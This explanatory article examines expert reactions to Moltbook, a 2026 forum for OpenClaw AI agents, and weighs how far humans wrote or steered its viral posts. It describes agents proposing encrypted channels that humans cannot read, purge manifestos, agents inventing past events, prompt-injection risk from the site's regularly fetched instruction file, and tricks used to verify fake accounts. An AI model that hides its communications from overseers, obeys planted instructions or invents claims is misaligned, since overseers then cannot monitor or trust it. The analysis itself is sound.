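# Expert and developer reactions to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, in 2026

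## What Moltbook was and how agents came to post there

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools and memory so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the forum on 28 January 2026, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, bought it in March. The site works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic forums called "submolts", and other agents comment and vote on them. The rules let people read but not write, and the homepage has the line "Humans welcome to observe".

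Screenshots of the posts spread across social media within days. In some, agents discussed whether they were conscious; in others, they founded a religion or proposed a language that people could not read. AI researchers, company staff and security specialists disagreed about how to interpret the posts. Some saw an early sign of machines organising themselves, while others thought people had staged the posts, or that the software's poor security mattered more than anything the agents wrote. Much of the disagreement was about how a given post had been produced, and Moltbook's design made several explanations possible.

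### Schlicht, his agent and OpenClaw

Schlicht runs Octane AI, a company that sells shopping quizzes and AI sales assistants to online stores. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* that Schlicht told the New York Times he wanted his agent to have a purpose that was "more than just managing to-dos or answering emails". According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a new Mac mini, installed an agent on it and named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. He then described the forum he wanted, and the agent built it. Lichtenberg also reads the site as a very good advertisement for AI agents, which Schlicht's company sells.

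The software on the Mac mini was OpenClaw, which most Moltbook accounts also ran on. OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created in late 2025. It had other names before it became Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, at the start of January 2026. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot later that month after Anthropic complained, then OpenClaw days later. Moltbook's users call their agents "moltys", continuing the lobster jokes in the earlier names.

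OpenClaw is software that runs a separate language model chosen by the user. It keeps the model running around the clock, lets it act online and sends the user updates through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram (Pillay, 2026, *Moltbook Is a Social Network for AI Bots. Here’s How It Works*). Most agents on Moltbook seemed to use Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models available. The agents run commands on the user's computer or on a rented machine in the cloud. According to the University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, an agent that can run a command to edit a Word document can also run one to publish something.

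Two features of OpenClaw made a site like Moltbook possible. One is the "skill", a package of written instructions for using a new service, sometimes with small programs attached. The other is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to carry out routine tasks, so it can act even when nobody has written to it, unlike an ordinary chatbot.

### From a link to a post

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, set out the joining procedure two days after the launch. Simon Willison is a programmer who writes widely read notes on language models, and his post quotes the instructions that the site gave to agents. The owner, meaning the person who set up the agent, had very little to do:

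1. The owner sends the agent a one-line message with a link to a file on Moltbook's website, asking it to read the file and follow the instructions.
2. The agent downloads the Moltbook skill. It contains ready-made commands for opening an account, reading the site, posting, commenting and creating new submolts.
3. The agent runs the command that registers an account. From then on it uses an access token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as that account.
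4. The agent passes a "claim link" to the owner, who publishes a tweet to prove that the account is theirs.
5. The agent adds an entry to its list of periodic tasks. If four or more hours have passed since its last visit, it must fetch a fresh file of instructions from moltbook.com, follow them and note the time.

Some news reports said that agents visited Moltbook every half hour and others said every four hours, because there were two different timers. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page says that an agent wakes every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. After waking, the agent follows Moltbook's rule and visits the site only if four hours have passed since its last visit, so most heartbeats don't lead to a visit.

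When enough time has passed, the agent reads what others have written and then posts, comments or does nothing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a separate mechanism that lets an agent reply at once when another account mentions it. An agent that its owner leaves alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals and reply at irregular times, and neither needs a person's approval. Ning Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, later used the regular timing of posts for attribution, which means deciding whether a post came from a person, from a person's instruction or from an agent acting unprompted.

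### Where a person could shape a post

An owner's influence began before the agent saw Moltbook, with the persona file, a text file named SOUL.md. OpenClaw's documentation describes it as holding "persona, boundaries, tone". Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that runs several such agents, lists personality, values and communication style among the contents. The software inserts the text of the file into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so the file influences everything the agent writes. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a post in which eudaemon_0, one of the busiest accounts on the site, calls SOUL.md "A file that says who we are".

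Owners could ask for a calm agent or an aggressive one, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Researchers at the Norwegian laboratory Simula found that the most prolific manipulators on the site were accounts named "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan". In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Riegler says of such agents: "They were instructed to have this behaviour." *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares a Moltbook agent to "a programmable persona", since the owner's files determine what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up.

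That is probably too strong for many accounts. A persona file can set an agent's character without determining what it posts about, and the agent's daily work also affects its posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early tour of the site by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an agent whose Indonesian owner used it to remind the family of prayer times. On Moltbook, it offered other agents an Islamic perspective on their situation. Nothing suggests that the owner had asked for this.

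Owners could also message their agents at any time, without waiting for the heartbeat, and tell them to post. Alexander imagined instructions ranging from "Post about whatever you want", through a request for a certain topic, to a finished text for the agent to publish word for word. He doubted that word-for-word dictation could explain the whole site, because the comments arrived too fast for people to be writing them all. He also asked his own Claude-based agent to take part, and it wrote comments much like the others on the site. His test is good evidence that the models could produce this sort of material without a script, but it doesn't show who was behind any particular famous post. He warned on Astral Codex Ten that any especially interesting post might have started with a human.

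A different person, Schlicht or whoever controlled the files on his server, influenced the site's own suggestions. The skill that every agent installed suggested topics for posts. Li quotes one suggestion, "share something you helped your human with today"; others were to seek help with a difficult task or to start a conversation about life as an AI. The phrase "my human" then appeared throughout Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found it about 94 times per thousand messages in the first three and a half days. The installation file already contained "your human", though a newcomer could mistake the phrase for slang that the agents had developed among themselves.

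It is harder to say how far the suggestions reached. Only about 2.5% of the posts in Li's data closely matched the proposed topics, but those posts averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. The site's prompts therefore had more influence on what visitors saw than on what agents wrote overall. Because agents kept fetching fresh instructions, the operator could change the suggestions for all of them at once.

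Finally, a person could post without an agent. Moltbook gave people no button for posting, and agents posted through an API, an interface that accepts commands from other programs. But anyone with a valid access token could send the same commands, and nothing in them showed whether a person or an agent had written them. A Wired reporter passed as a bot this way with some help from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, and WBUR (2026) described other users who had found ways around the bots-only rule. An exposed database also briefly let outsiders post as other people's agents.

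Some academic work nevertheless assumed that the rule was followed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop", which is true of the site's intended design but not of how people used it. In February, Moltbook added a test to keep people out, a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person can, but it was far from reliable. The test led to a brief suspension for eudaemon_0, although *Autoreflection* found that nearly a fifth of that account's comments had followed the previous one in under a second, too fast for a human typist. A person could also pass the test by giving the puzzle to a model.

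Visitors to the site could not see how a post came about. The page showed an account name and the text, whether an agent wrote the post unprompted or its owner pasted it in. Li uses the term "human-seeded" for threads that appear to have begun with a person. The term is also useful for any post that a person wrote, ordered or steered, even if an agent's account published it.

### Accounts, agents and owners

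Early reports often gave a single figure for the number of "AI agents on Moltbook", usually the homepage's count of registrations. A program could register by sending one command, and at first nothing stopped it from doing so thousands of times. Claiming the account by tweet was a separate step, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. When the total stood at about 1.6 million, Fortune (2026) noted that Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, had told reporters he directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If so, his agent had registered more than half of the total.

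Far fewer agents were active, meaning that they had posted or commented at least once. David Holtz of Columbia Business School downloaded the site's contents on 31 January and found 6,159 active agents, when more than 150,000 had registered. He attributes the gap to the many registered agents that never post. Most of those that did write soon stopped. Li counted 55,932 authors by 10 February, and only 9,838 of them had published five or more posts.

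The number of active agents stayed well below the number of registered accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found 184,909 active agents between the launch and 6 October, and put this at about 12% of registered accounts. That share is on the high side because it uses an early total of 1.5 million registrations. By June the homepage showed almost 2.9 million, which would lower the share to about 6%.

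February's figures showed 1.5 million registered agents on Moltbook, but Wiz found only roughly 17,000 owners in the exposed database. One owner could run many accounts, so a single person might be behind many agents that agreed with one another.

The growth of the first week looks different depending on which column one reads:

| Date (2026) | Registered accounts | Activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
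| 28 January | – | 44 posts that day | Holtz |
| 29 January | – | about 400 posts that day | Holtz |
| 30 January | 32,912 | about 7,400 posts and 57,600 comments that day | Willison; Holtz |
| 31 January | more than 150,000 | 6,159 agents active so far | Li; Holtz |
| 2 February | 1.5 million | more than 124,000 posts so far | Platformer |
| 5 February | more than 1.6 million | – | Fortune |

The jump on 30 January coincided with the first wave of public attention. Nearly all of the 4,532 submolts in Holtz's data were created that day, and only 486 contained any posts.

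### The posts that drew attention

Much of what the agents wrote was mundane, unlike the posts that spread beyond Moltbook. When Alexander toured the site, the most upvoted post described a routine coding job, and the second was a complaint in Chinese about forgetting things when the software compresses an agent's memory. The site also had useful technical tips and many cryptocurrency promotions.

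- Consciousness: agents wrote about whether they had experiences at all, and one widely shared post envied humans because "at least they have the subjective certainty of experience".
- Complaints about owners: some posts took an adversarial tone towards the humans the agents worked for, including in a submolt for "legal advice" to agents.
- Crustafarianism: on 29 January an account announced a lobster-themed religion with "63 Prophet seats" still open, and a man later wrote that his agent had started its submolt "while I slept".
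- Private languages and encrypted channels: after one agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", others proposed a language or a channel that people could not read.
- Manifestos against humanity: from 30 January a few accounts published declarations that humans were obsolete.

Li estimated how common each of these kinds of post was by searching everything posted before the site's shutdown on 31 January for typical keywords. Keywords for consciousness appeared in about 10% of the content, those for secret languages in 0.75%, for Crustafarianism in 0.51% and for hostility to humans in 0.43%. Keyword counts are imprecise, since a post that mocks a manifesto can contain the same keywords as the manifesto itself, but the material that most alarmed outside readers made up a very small part of the site.

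## 28 to 31 January: the first reactions, from excitement to alarm

Few people outside the site noticed Moltbook in its first two days. The first widely read reactions came on Friday 30 January. By the end of Saturday, prominent people in AI had compared it to science fiction, warned about its security and linked it to the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control.

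The first reactions mixed three claims. Some people said only that so many capable agents had never before written to one another in public. Others said that agents were organising themselves, forming groups and starting projects that no person had asked for. The most alarmed said that agents were turning against people. The number of agents is some evidence that this was new. Showing that agents were organising themselves would require knowing how each post came about, which the site didn't reveal. Showing that they were hostile would also require some sign that they would act on what they wrote.

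### Alexander's tour and Willison's first post

Scott Alexander was writing *Best Of Moltbook* for his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in the early hours of 30 January. He had expected an AI forum to become strange because he knew of experiments in which language models talk to each other without a user, including Anthropic's finding that two copies of Claude drift into talk of "cosmic bliss". Moltbook still surprised him. He described it as straddling the line between AIs that imitate a social network and AIs that have one, and called it "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want".

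Alexander's own Claude wrote comments much like the other agents', and he then asked it whether they were sincere or just an imitation of people. It answered that they were probably a mixture, and pointed out that its comment about the gap between sessions had mentioned the files it was debugging for him, so the topic applied to its real situation. Alexander thought this didn't settle the question, because nobody knows how to interpret the answer either.

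Outside records were more useful, though not decisive. An agent called Emma told a story about its owner from the year before. Alexander doubted it because OpenClaw had existed only since the end of December, and other agents doubted it too. Emma replied that the owner had described the episode on Reddit. Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old and named an assistant called Emma. The event may well have happened, but an OpenClaw agent could hardly have remembered it, and he wondered whether the owner had suggested the post. A developer who posts as N8 Programs reported that his own agent had described a conversation with "its human" that never took place.

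Alexander admired the posts, calling them the work of "a bizarre and beautiful new lifeform", but made no claim about consciousness or moral worth. Some of his readers were more frightened. One, signing as GKC, wrote that the article had changed their view of AI from a threat worth monitoring to "dear God, what have we done?" GKC was scared because the agents seemed so human, appearing to examine their own mental states and their duties to their owners without being asked.

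Simon Willison, writing the same day, was as entertained as Alexander but much more worried, though not about the agents' opinions. He dismissed the posts on consciousness and identity as "the expected science fiction slop" and preferred the practical ones. In one, an agent explained how it could operate its owner's Android phone from a remote server. It had opened Google Maps and scrolled through TikTok. In his favourite, an agent reported that its text became corrupted whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's copy protection. Willison thought Anthropic's content filter was the cause.

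The phone post also helps to explain Willison's worry. OpenClaw agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that someone has planted and follows it as an instruction. An agent that controls its owner's phone, email and files can do a lot of damage that way. Willison picked OpenClaw as the software "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. He expected people who had got away with one risk to take bigger ones until something terrible happened. Moltbook's regular instruction file added another risk, because agents would follow whatever the site's owner, or an intruder, put there. Willison had not dared to install OpenClaw himself, but he thought the demand for such assistants was real and asked whether anyone could build a safe one.

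### Karpathy and Musk

Andrej Karpathy's first post about Moltbook heads the list of the day's most popular AI tweets in Latent Space's *Moltbook* (2026), a digest covering 29 and 30 January. Karpathy, a researcher who co-founded OpenAI and once led AI at Tesla, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". In discussions of AI, a takeoff is a period in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, usually by helping to improve itself. Karpathy hedged with "adjacent" and didn't say that a takeoff had begun, but he stated as fact that agents were "self-organizing" and discussing, among other things, how to speak privately.

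He had claimed an agent account on the site, but his post relied on screenshots another X user had shared about an agent that wanted encrypted channels. Platformer later reported that the screenshots were fake. That seems too strong for the encryption request, since other outlets quoted it at length and an agent's account acknowledged it as its own, though neither fact shows who was behind it.

Some people accused Karpathy of hype, and he answered late that Friday in a longer post, much of which Ma (2026) quotes in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*. Karpathy conceded that the site was "a dumpster fire right now", but he argued that nobody had before seen 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, connected through one lasting shared space. He expected hard-to-predict effects, such as text that spreads between agents like a virus. He doubted that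 a coordinated "skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was forming, but was more certain that Moltbook was a security nightmare.

His argument was weakest on the number, which counted registrations. By Holtz's count, only about one in twenty-four of those accounts had written anything. Even so, his claim that this was new holds up fairly well. Platformer recalls a well-known 2023 experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google put just 25 agents in a simulated town. Moltbook had thousands, and many of them had access to their owners' real files and accounts.

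Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Yeah" on Friday when Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote "We're in the singularity". On Saturday Musk wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. According to the Daily Dot, he was quoting Karpathy's longer post.

Many people took this as an alarm. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to*, contrasts Musk's "much more ominous take" with the title of Willison's blog post, and leaves out Willison's security warning. But Musk's words contain no warning. He mentioned no particular Moltbook post and said nothing about secrecy or hostility, and his sentence about the Sun was about how much energy humanity has yet to harness. The word "singularity" doesn't make his meaning clear either. Ma points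 out that the futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it to mean the merging of human and artificial intelligence, which he expects by 2045.

### Two OpenAI employees

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, joked about "a quite extraordinary containment breach" of "mainstream yudposting", meaning that well-known commentators had started to write like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat had written that anyone who takes AI seriously must have "the occasional Yudkowskian moment". Achiam added that it felt like the first second of a roller coaster's drop. He evidently expected faster change, but he made no claim about the agents' goals. Latent Space also lists him among researchers who saw 2026 as a chance to test, outside the laboratory, whether AI systems behave as intended and whether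 people can observe what they do.

When someone noted that agents were already talking about leaving Moltbook for a new platform, Yudkowsky wryly remarked that people in 2015 would have been sure that such complaints were a sign of sapience.

The other OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, discussed how far to believe the screenshots and videos. Viemccoy predicted that material from Moltbook would seem fake or exaggerated even to people who knew well what models could do. Another user objected that such people must not have known as much as they thought. Viemccoy disagreed, replying that much of the material came from a part of the internet, full of start-up founders and cryptocurrency promoters, where people had strong incentives to fake things. Viemccoy thought everything in the material was possible and that the right policy was "trust but verify". This was more careful than most of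 what people wrote that weekend, because it distinguished what models can produce from what a given screenshot proves.

### Were agents organising themselves?

Alexander found some of the better evidence that agents were creating the submolts, Moltbook's forums. While he was writing, several new ones appeared every minute, too many for people to be making by hand. He first supposed that the site's owner had set a model to generate funny ones, but then he noticed that many of the welcome posts came from ordinary accounts, a different one each time. "Unless the conspiracy goes really deep, I think they're for real," he concluded on Astral Codex Ten. This makes it likely that agents created the submolts, but an owner could have told an agent to do so. Most of the new submolts stayed empty, so agents were founding communities much more often than joining them.

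Itamar Golan, a founder of Prompt Security, saw a submolt in which agents reported faults in the site. He wrote that "No one asked them to do this" and that we might already live in the singularity. He could not have known that no one had asked, since any owner could have proposed the topic.

*36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization*, an early post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, also takes events at face value. It lists the new religion, the submolt for reporting faults and an agent that phoned its owner in the morning. It says the agents had joined a "multi-agent hivemind" and asks what will happen once millions of them use encryption to coordinate and build their own infrastructure.

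In a correction dated 31 January, the author wrote that most of the registered agents were probably fake and that about 10,000 had been verified. The author added that, according to many people, humans had produced most of the interesting posts. One commenter said the crux was how much of the interesting material came from detailed human requests. Two others discussed how to persuade the agents. One had wanted to explain that superintelligence would threaten agents as well as people, but withdrew that wording after the other, Anna, argued that groups respond better to something to aim for than to something to avoid.

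On 31 January, Ma quoted Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, as saying that Moltbook was "creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs". In this explanation, each agent continues a story that others have begun, so thousands of agents can seem to be working together even if they have no plan. Mollick expected "very weird outcomes", and thought it would be hard to tell real events from role-play. His account fits the religion rather well but the fault reports less well, because an agent that describes a real fault on the site is doing something useful even if it is also role-playing.

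### The alarmed posts

The most frightened reactions concerned hostility to people. Bryan Johnson, a technology investor known for his attempts to avoid ageing, shared a screenshot of a post titled "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" and called it "terrifying". The manifesto describes humans as a "plague" that does not need to exist (Landymore, *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*). Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, wrote on 31 January: "This is the first time I'm a little scared". The day before, an account that teaches people to program with AI had announced that the agents were "going rogue" and wanted privacy from humans. Thinc.blog (2026) preserves both of these posts.

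A post by Alex Reibman, a founder of AgentOps, whose software monitors AI agents, reached about 20 million views. He wrote that Anthropic's headquarters "must be in full freak out mode" because its models "were clearly not lobotomized enough" and had begun to "exhibit anti-human behavior" once they had their own social network. By "lobotomized" he meant trained to be harmless. He also pointed out that many owners ran their agents on separate computers that never switched off, and called the combination "a micro doomsday machine".

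Reibman was right about the computers, but his evidence for "anti-human behavior" was only what agents had written, and he didn't describe an agent harming anyone. The manifestos were also rare, though votes made them prominent. A LessWrong commenter noticed that the purge manifesto was Moltbook's third most upvoted post. The commenter wondered who had told the agents such things, then remembered that they had been trained on the entire internet.

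Kevin Fischer's warning of 30 January is harder to dismiss. Fischer, who founded Open Souls, a start-up that built AI characters, said that very little had truly concerned him in many years of work on identity and action. He wrote that people were now "playing with fire" by encouraging "entities with no moral grounding" and giving them full access to their owners' personal resources, on a large scale. His argument doesn't depend on agents hating anyone or on the viral posts being genuine, because an agent that is only playing a character can still delete files or spend money if the character would. His claim that the agents have "no moral grounding" is doubtful, because most of them seemed to run on Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse harmful requests. Fischer gave no evidence that this training had stopped working on Moltbook.

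Douthat took a middle position. He observed that stories of AI doom usually involve a single godlike intelligence, but he saw Moltbook as a sign that a group of moderately capable AIs "could self-radicalize" and attempt something like Skynet together. His claim was weaker than Reibman's because it described only what might happen, and it was more reasonable to make from a few days of posts.

### The request for encrypted channels

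All three claims came from one Moltbook post, "Your private conversations shouldn't be public infrastructure", by the agent eudaemon_0. The Blaze quotes the agent's complaint that every meaningful conversation on the site was public, so agents had to "perform for an audience" of their humans, the platform and anyone watching the feed. The agent wrote that this was fine for introductions and "hot takes", but not for "the conversations that matter most". It proposed encrypted messaging between agents, so that "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read their messages unless they chose to share them.

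On 30 January an X user called valens shared the proposal with the comment "it's over". Jerry Liu, a founder of the AI software company LlamaIndex, was among those who felt they were watching the start of an episode of *Black Mirror*, the dystopian television series. Latent Space called private communication between agents the "red line" that people noticed first. Such communication is a serious concern because people can catch agents planning something harmful only if they can read what the agents tell one another. Alexander had made this point in his tour, citing *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which much depends on whether humans can follow the conversations of a company's AI systems.

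Journalists disagreed about how to take the request. Ma wrote on 31 January that it had raised alarm about agents that "may conspire to go rogue", but cautioned that people might have written or prompted the most sensational posts. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, cites reports without this caveat that described the agents as discussing private channels "spontaneously" and "without human intervention". Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* instead described the bots as "performing autonomy". Its reporter followed up one agent's claim to have built a private platform and found that the website seemed to be empty.

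Eudaemon_0's account then replied to Karpathy on X that the encryption was "the opposite" of "agent vs. human". The agent described itself as half of a "human-AI dyad" and said its owner, the other half, could read every post and encrypted message. It said a product called ClaudeConnect would protect their conversations from third parties, much as the messaging app Signal does for two people. It added that it had reached the top of Moltbook's leaderboard in 48 hours by working with its owner "every step of the way". An agent gave Fischer a similar answer that also described a dyad.

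The reply doesn't fit the original proposal well. In the proposal, owners were part of the audience agents needed to escape, and "not even the humans" could read the messages, but in the reply the humans involved could see everything. The agent or its owner may have adjusted the message for worried human readers. Alexander reported a few days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) that the owner had made the app, ClaudeConnect, himself, which suggests a plainer motive for both texts. The post and the reply, which came from the same account, were therefore weak evidence for or against a revolt.

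Two related posts also looked less sinister in context. "The humans are screenshotting us" became famous as an agent's complaint about surveillance, but according to The Decoder, the agent was addressing its human observers and told them that agents were building infrastructure with their human partners. An X user traced one proposal for an agent-only language to the agent's owner, and reported that the owner had not prompted it and that the agent maintained it had only been looking for a more efficient way to communicate.

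## 30 January to 6 February: evidence that people wrote or steered the viral posts

Harlan Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. During the first weekend, he checked the sources of the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication and posted his findings on X. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his post, which begins "PSA: A lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". Stewart wrote that two of the screenshots "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and the third was "a post that doesn't exist".

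*No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) describes the screenshots behind the panic. In one, an agent asked whether agents should create a language only they could understand. In another, an agent asked why they communicated in English at all, and in a third an agent seemed to suggest that bots "need private spaces" away from people. According to Brown, a post proposing private communication may never have existed, and the owner of a bot that suggested a new language was marketing an app for messages between AIs. Brown doesn't match every finding to a screenshot, but eudaemon_0's request for encryption fits the other marketing case, since the agent's owner had made ClaudeConnect, the app it recommended.

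Stewart could make these connections because owners claim their agents by tweet, which links each agent to an X account where anyone can see what the owner is selling. In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, an article for The Verge, Field (2026) says the two agents were linked this way to people who "conveniently happen to be marketing AI messaging apps".

The link gives the owner a motive, but it doesn't show that the owner typed the post or asked for it. An agent that regularly helps someone build a messaging app might well bring up messaging unprompted. After finding out who had made ClaudeConnect, Alexander thought eudaemon_0 was probably a case of "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control. Fortune (2026) suggested that the idea could also have come from sites such as Reddit, which models learn from and where people constantly ask to move conversations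 to private messages.

The missing post is harder to judge. Stewart said it didn't exist, while Brown wrote only that it may never have existed. Somebody could have forged the screenshot, but the post's author or the site could also have deleted it, and Moltbook was hard to search at the time.

Some news sites overstated his findings. 9to5Mac reported that Stewart had looked into the more widely cited posts "and found that they were fake", although he had said that two of the three were on the site. One X user, Melinda Chu, accused MIRI of minimising the affair for Anthropic's sake. The accusation is odd, because MIRI is among the organisations most worried about AI, and Stewart had more reason than most to want the posts to be genuine. He told Field that AI scheming was a real concern, but that Moltbook was not "a very clean experiment" for observing it.

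### Passing as a bot

It was much easier to test whether a person could post as an agent. Wired reporter Reece Rogers passed as a bot and found it easy, according to Engadget. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* uses Rogers's test to support the description in Wiz's security report of the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But Rogers showed that a person can publish their own writing under a bot's name, whereas someone who operates a fleet of bots may leave all the writing to them. Fortune (2026) made a similar leap when it inferred from Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner that most agents were "not autonomous at all".

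On Sunday 1 February, an X user called KookCapitalLLC published screenshots that, according to the Daily Dot, showed the user directing a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity". The user concluded that everything on Moltbook was fake and "just humans posting through the backend". The screenshots don't support this, since they show a bot posting on a person's orders.

Alexander had noticed a tender post about Elon Musk under the name of Grok, xAI's chatbot. He was sure it was fake, because Grok lacked the software that an agent needs to post on Moltbook, yet Grok's real X account had verified the Moltbook account. He guessed that somebody had asked Grok on X to repeat the verification message. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who was testing the site's security that weekend, told Field that he had done much the same thing. He had talked to Grok on X until it posted the code phrase that Moltbook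 uses for verification, which gave him a verified account named Grok-1.

Verification therefore proved only that some X account had posted a phrase. In principle this also weakens Stewart's method, though a person selling an app is less likely than a chatbot to post a code phrase at a stranger's request.

O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted some of the most viral posts, but he told Field that he had not investigated it. He thought the human share was "close to impossible to measure" because nobody could trace a post's origin beyond the API. He also thought that some people were exploiting the fear of a robot takeover. In the longer post that followed his excited first one, Karpathy wrote that a lot of the activity was "explicitly prompted and fake" and meant to turn attention into a share of advertising revenue.

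### The charge of theatre

On 6 February, MIT Technology Review published an article by Will Douglas Heaven that called Moltbook "peak AI theater". The security specialist Schneier (2026) recommends the article and quotes its main argument in *On Moltbook*. Heaven noted that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments. He argued that people had also directed the posts that bots did write, which he described as "more puppetry than autonomy".

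Heaven cited Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that develops agent-based systems for businesses. He said that people are involved in setup, prompting and publishing, and that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Heaven added that people must create and verify their bots' accounts and write the prompts that determine how the bots behave.

Greyling is right about the setup but overstates the rest, because an agent woken by its heartbeat can post without anyone's approval. The owner has directed it to take part but may not know what it will write or when. Joelle Renstrom's essay for WBUR makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. She writes that when people prompt their bots to post, the words are AI-generated, as in a ChatGPT answer, but the bot didn't have the idea without "human urging". She adds that someone with several bots can have them talk to one another to make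 a topic more visible.

Heaven's article also discussed the post that Karpathy had shared. It originally said that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post. Business Today (2026) preserves that wording, which MIT Technology Review later changed. Together with Platformer's report of fake screenshots, this left three possible explanations: an agent whose owner had an app to promote wrote the post, a person typed it, or the screenshot was fake and the post never existed. The first is still the most likely, because the agent's account had acknowledged the encryption post.

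A week later, Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, cited Heaven's findings and argued that the hype was not limited to the faked posts. They write the newsletter of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that criticises claims made for AI. They argued that agents are nothing new, only language models with access to more of a user's computer, and that a model trained partly on Reddit will produce Reddit-like replies to Reddit-like input. They called the result "at best interactive fiction", and thought people who saw new group behaviour in it were reading it into the text.

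Muldowney and colleagues could call the posts fiction even if agents had written every word unprompted. They support this view with research showing that "emergent" AI abilities depended on how the researchers chose to measure them, but the comparison is loose. Researchers can investigate whether agents on a forum affect one another's behaviour without deciding whether the posts are sincere.

### Four degrees of human involvement

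"Fake" was covering several different things by this point. Stewart made some of the necessary distinctions himself. Fortune reports that he expected a mixture of posts written by people, posts written by AI, and posts written by AI on a topic that a person had chosen. His own findings also call for a category for posts that were never on the site, and the persona file gives owners an influence that is weaker than choosing a topic. That makes four degrees of human involvement:

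- Forged screenshot: the post never appeared on Moltbook.
- Typed by a person: the post appeared under an agent's name, but a person wrote the words.
- Ordered by a person: the agent wrote the words because someone told it to make that post or cover that topic.
- Shaped only by a persona file: the agent chose what to post, and the file was the owner's only influence.

| Case | Evidence | Degree it establishes |
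|---|---|---|
| Screenshot proposing private communication | Stewart reported that the post didn't exist | Probably forged; deletion is possible |
| Agent publishing its owner's credit card details | Platformer reported that it was fake | Forged or staged |
| Test for bots that required 10,000 clicks in under a second | Platformer reported that it was fake | Forged or staged |
| Rogers's posts for Wired | The reporter described posing as a bot | Typed by a person |
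| "Grok" account | O'Reilly explained how he got it verified | A person controlled the account; the author of the words is unknown |
| Plan to "overthrow humanity" | The owner published the instruction | Ordered by a person |
| Eudaemon_0's encryption request | The owner made the app it recommended | None of the four; the owner had a motive |
| "Captain Clawd", who talks like a pirate | The agent stays in one stock character | Probably shaped by a persona file |

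The strongest evidence comes from people who set out to show that posts could be faked. Their demonstrations prove that Moltbook couldn't keep human authors out, but not who wrote the posts that had frightened people. The encryption request caused far more alarm than any demonstration, but the only evidence that a person wrote or steered it concerns the owner's interests.

Other signs were even weaker. Brown mentions readers who noticed that the tone of the posts varied wildly, with some sounding much more like speech than others, but she says this proves nothing. Tech Brew (2026) treated identical messages as a sign that people were nudging the bots, which is possible, but a script can also post one text from many accounts, and agents that run on the same model and read the same instructions will often write similar things. False stories are also poor evidence that a person was involved.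 One agent thanked another for a new workflow and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs. Alexander pointed out that this was impossible, because OpenClaw agents had existed for only a few weeks. The agent had probably made it up, as N8 Programs's agent did with its imaginary conversation.

Alexander also searched X for what owners were telling their agents to do on Moltbook, and found four people or agents willing to discuss their prompts. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy", and one was "Post something provocative". These fall between an order and a persona file, because the owner asks for an effect and lets the agent choose the subject. Alexander thought the results were moderately interesting if "go viral" was typical. He warned that four was a very small number and that owners who had dictated the most striking posts would be the least likely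 to admit it.

Even so, such prompts could explain a lot, since overthrowing its owners is an obvious subject for an agent told to be provocative on a forum for AIs. Tech Brew wrote that any version of Moltbook would probably include a manifesto for destroying humanity, because people have written so many stories about it. The purge manifestos could therefore have appeared without a person writing them or even an owner wanting them.

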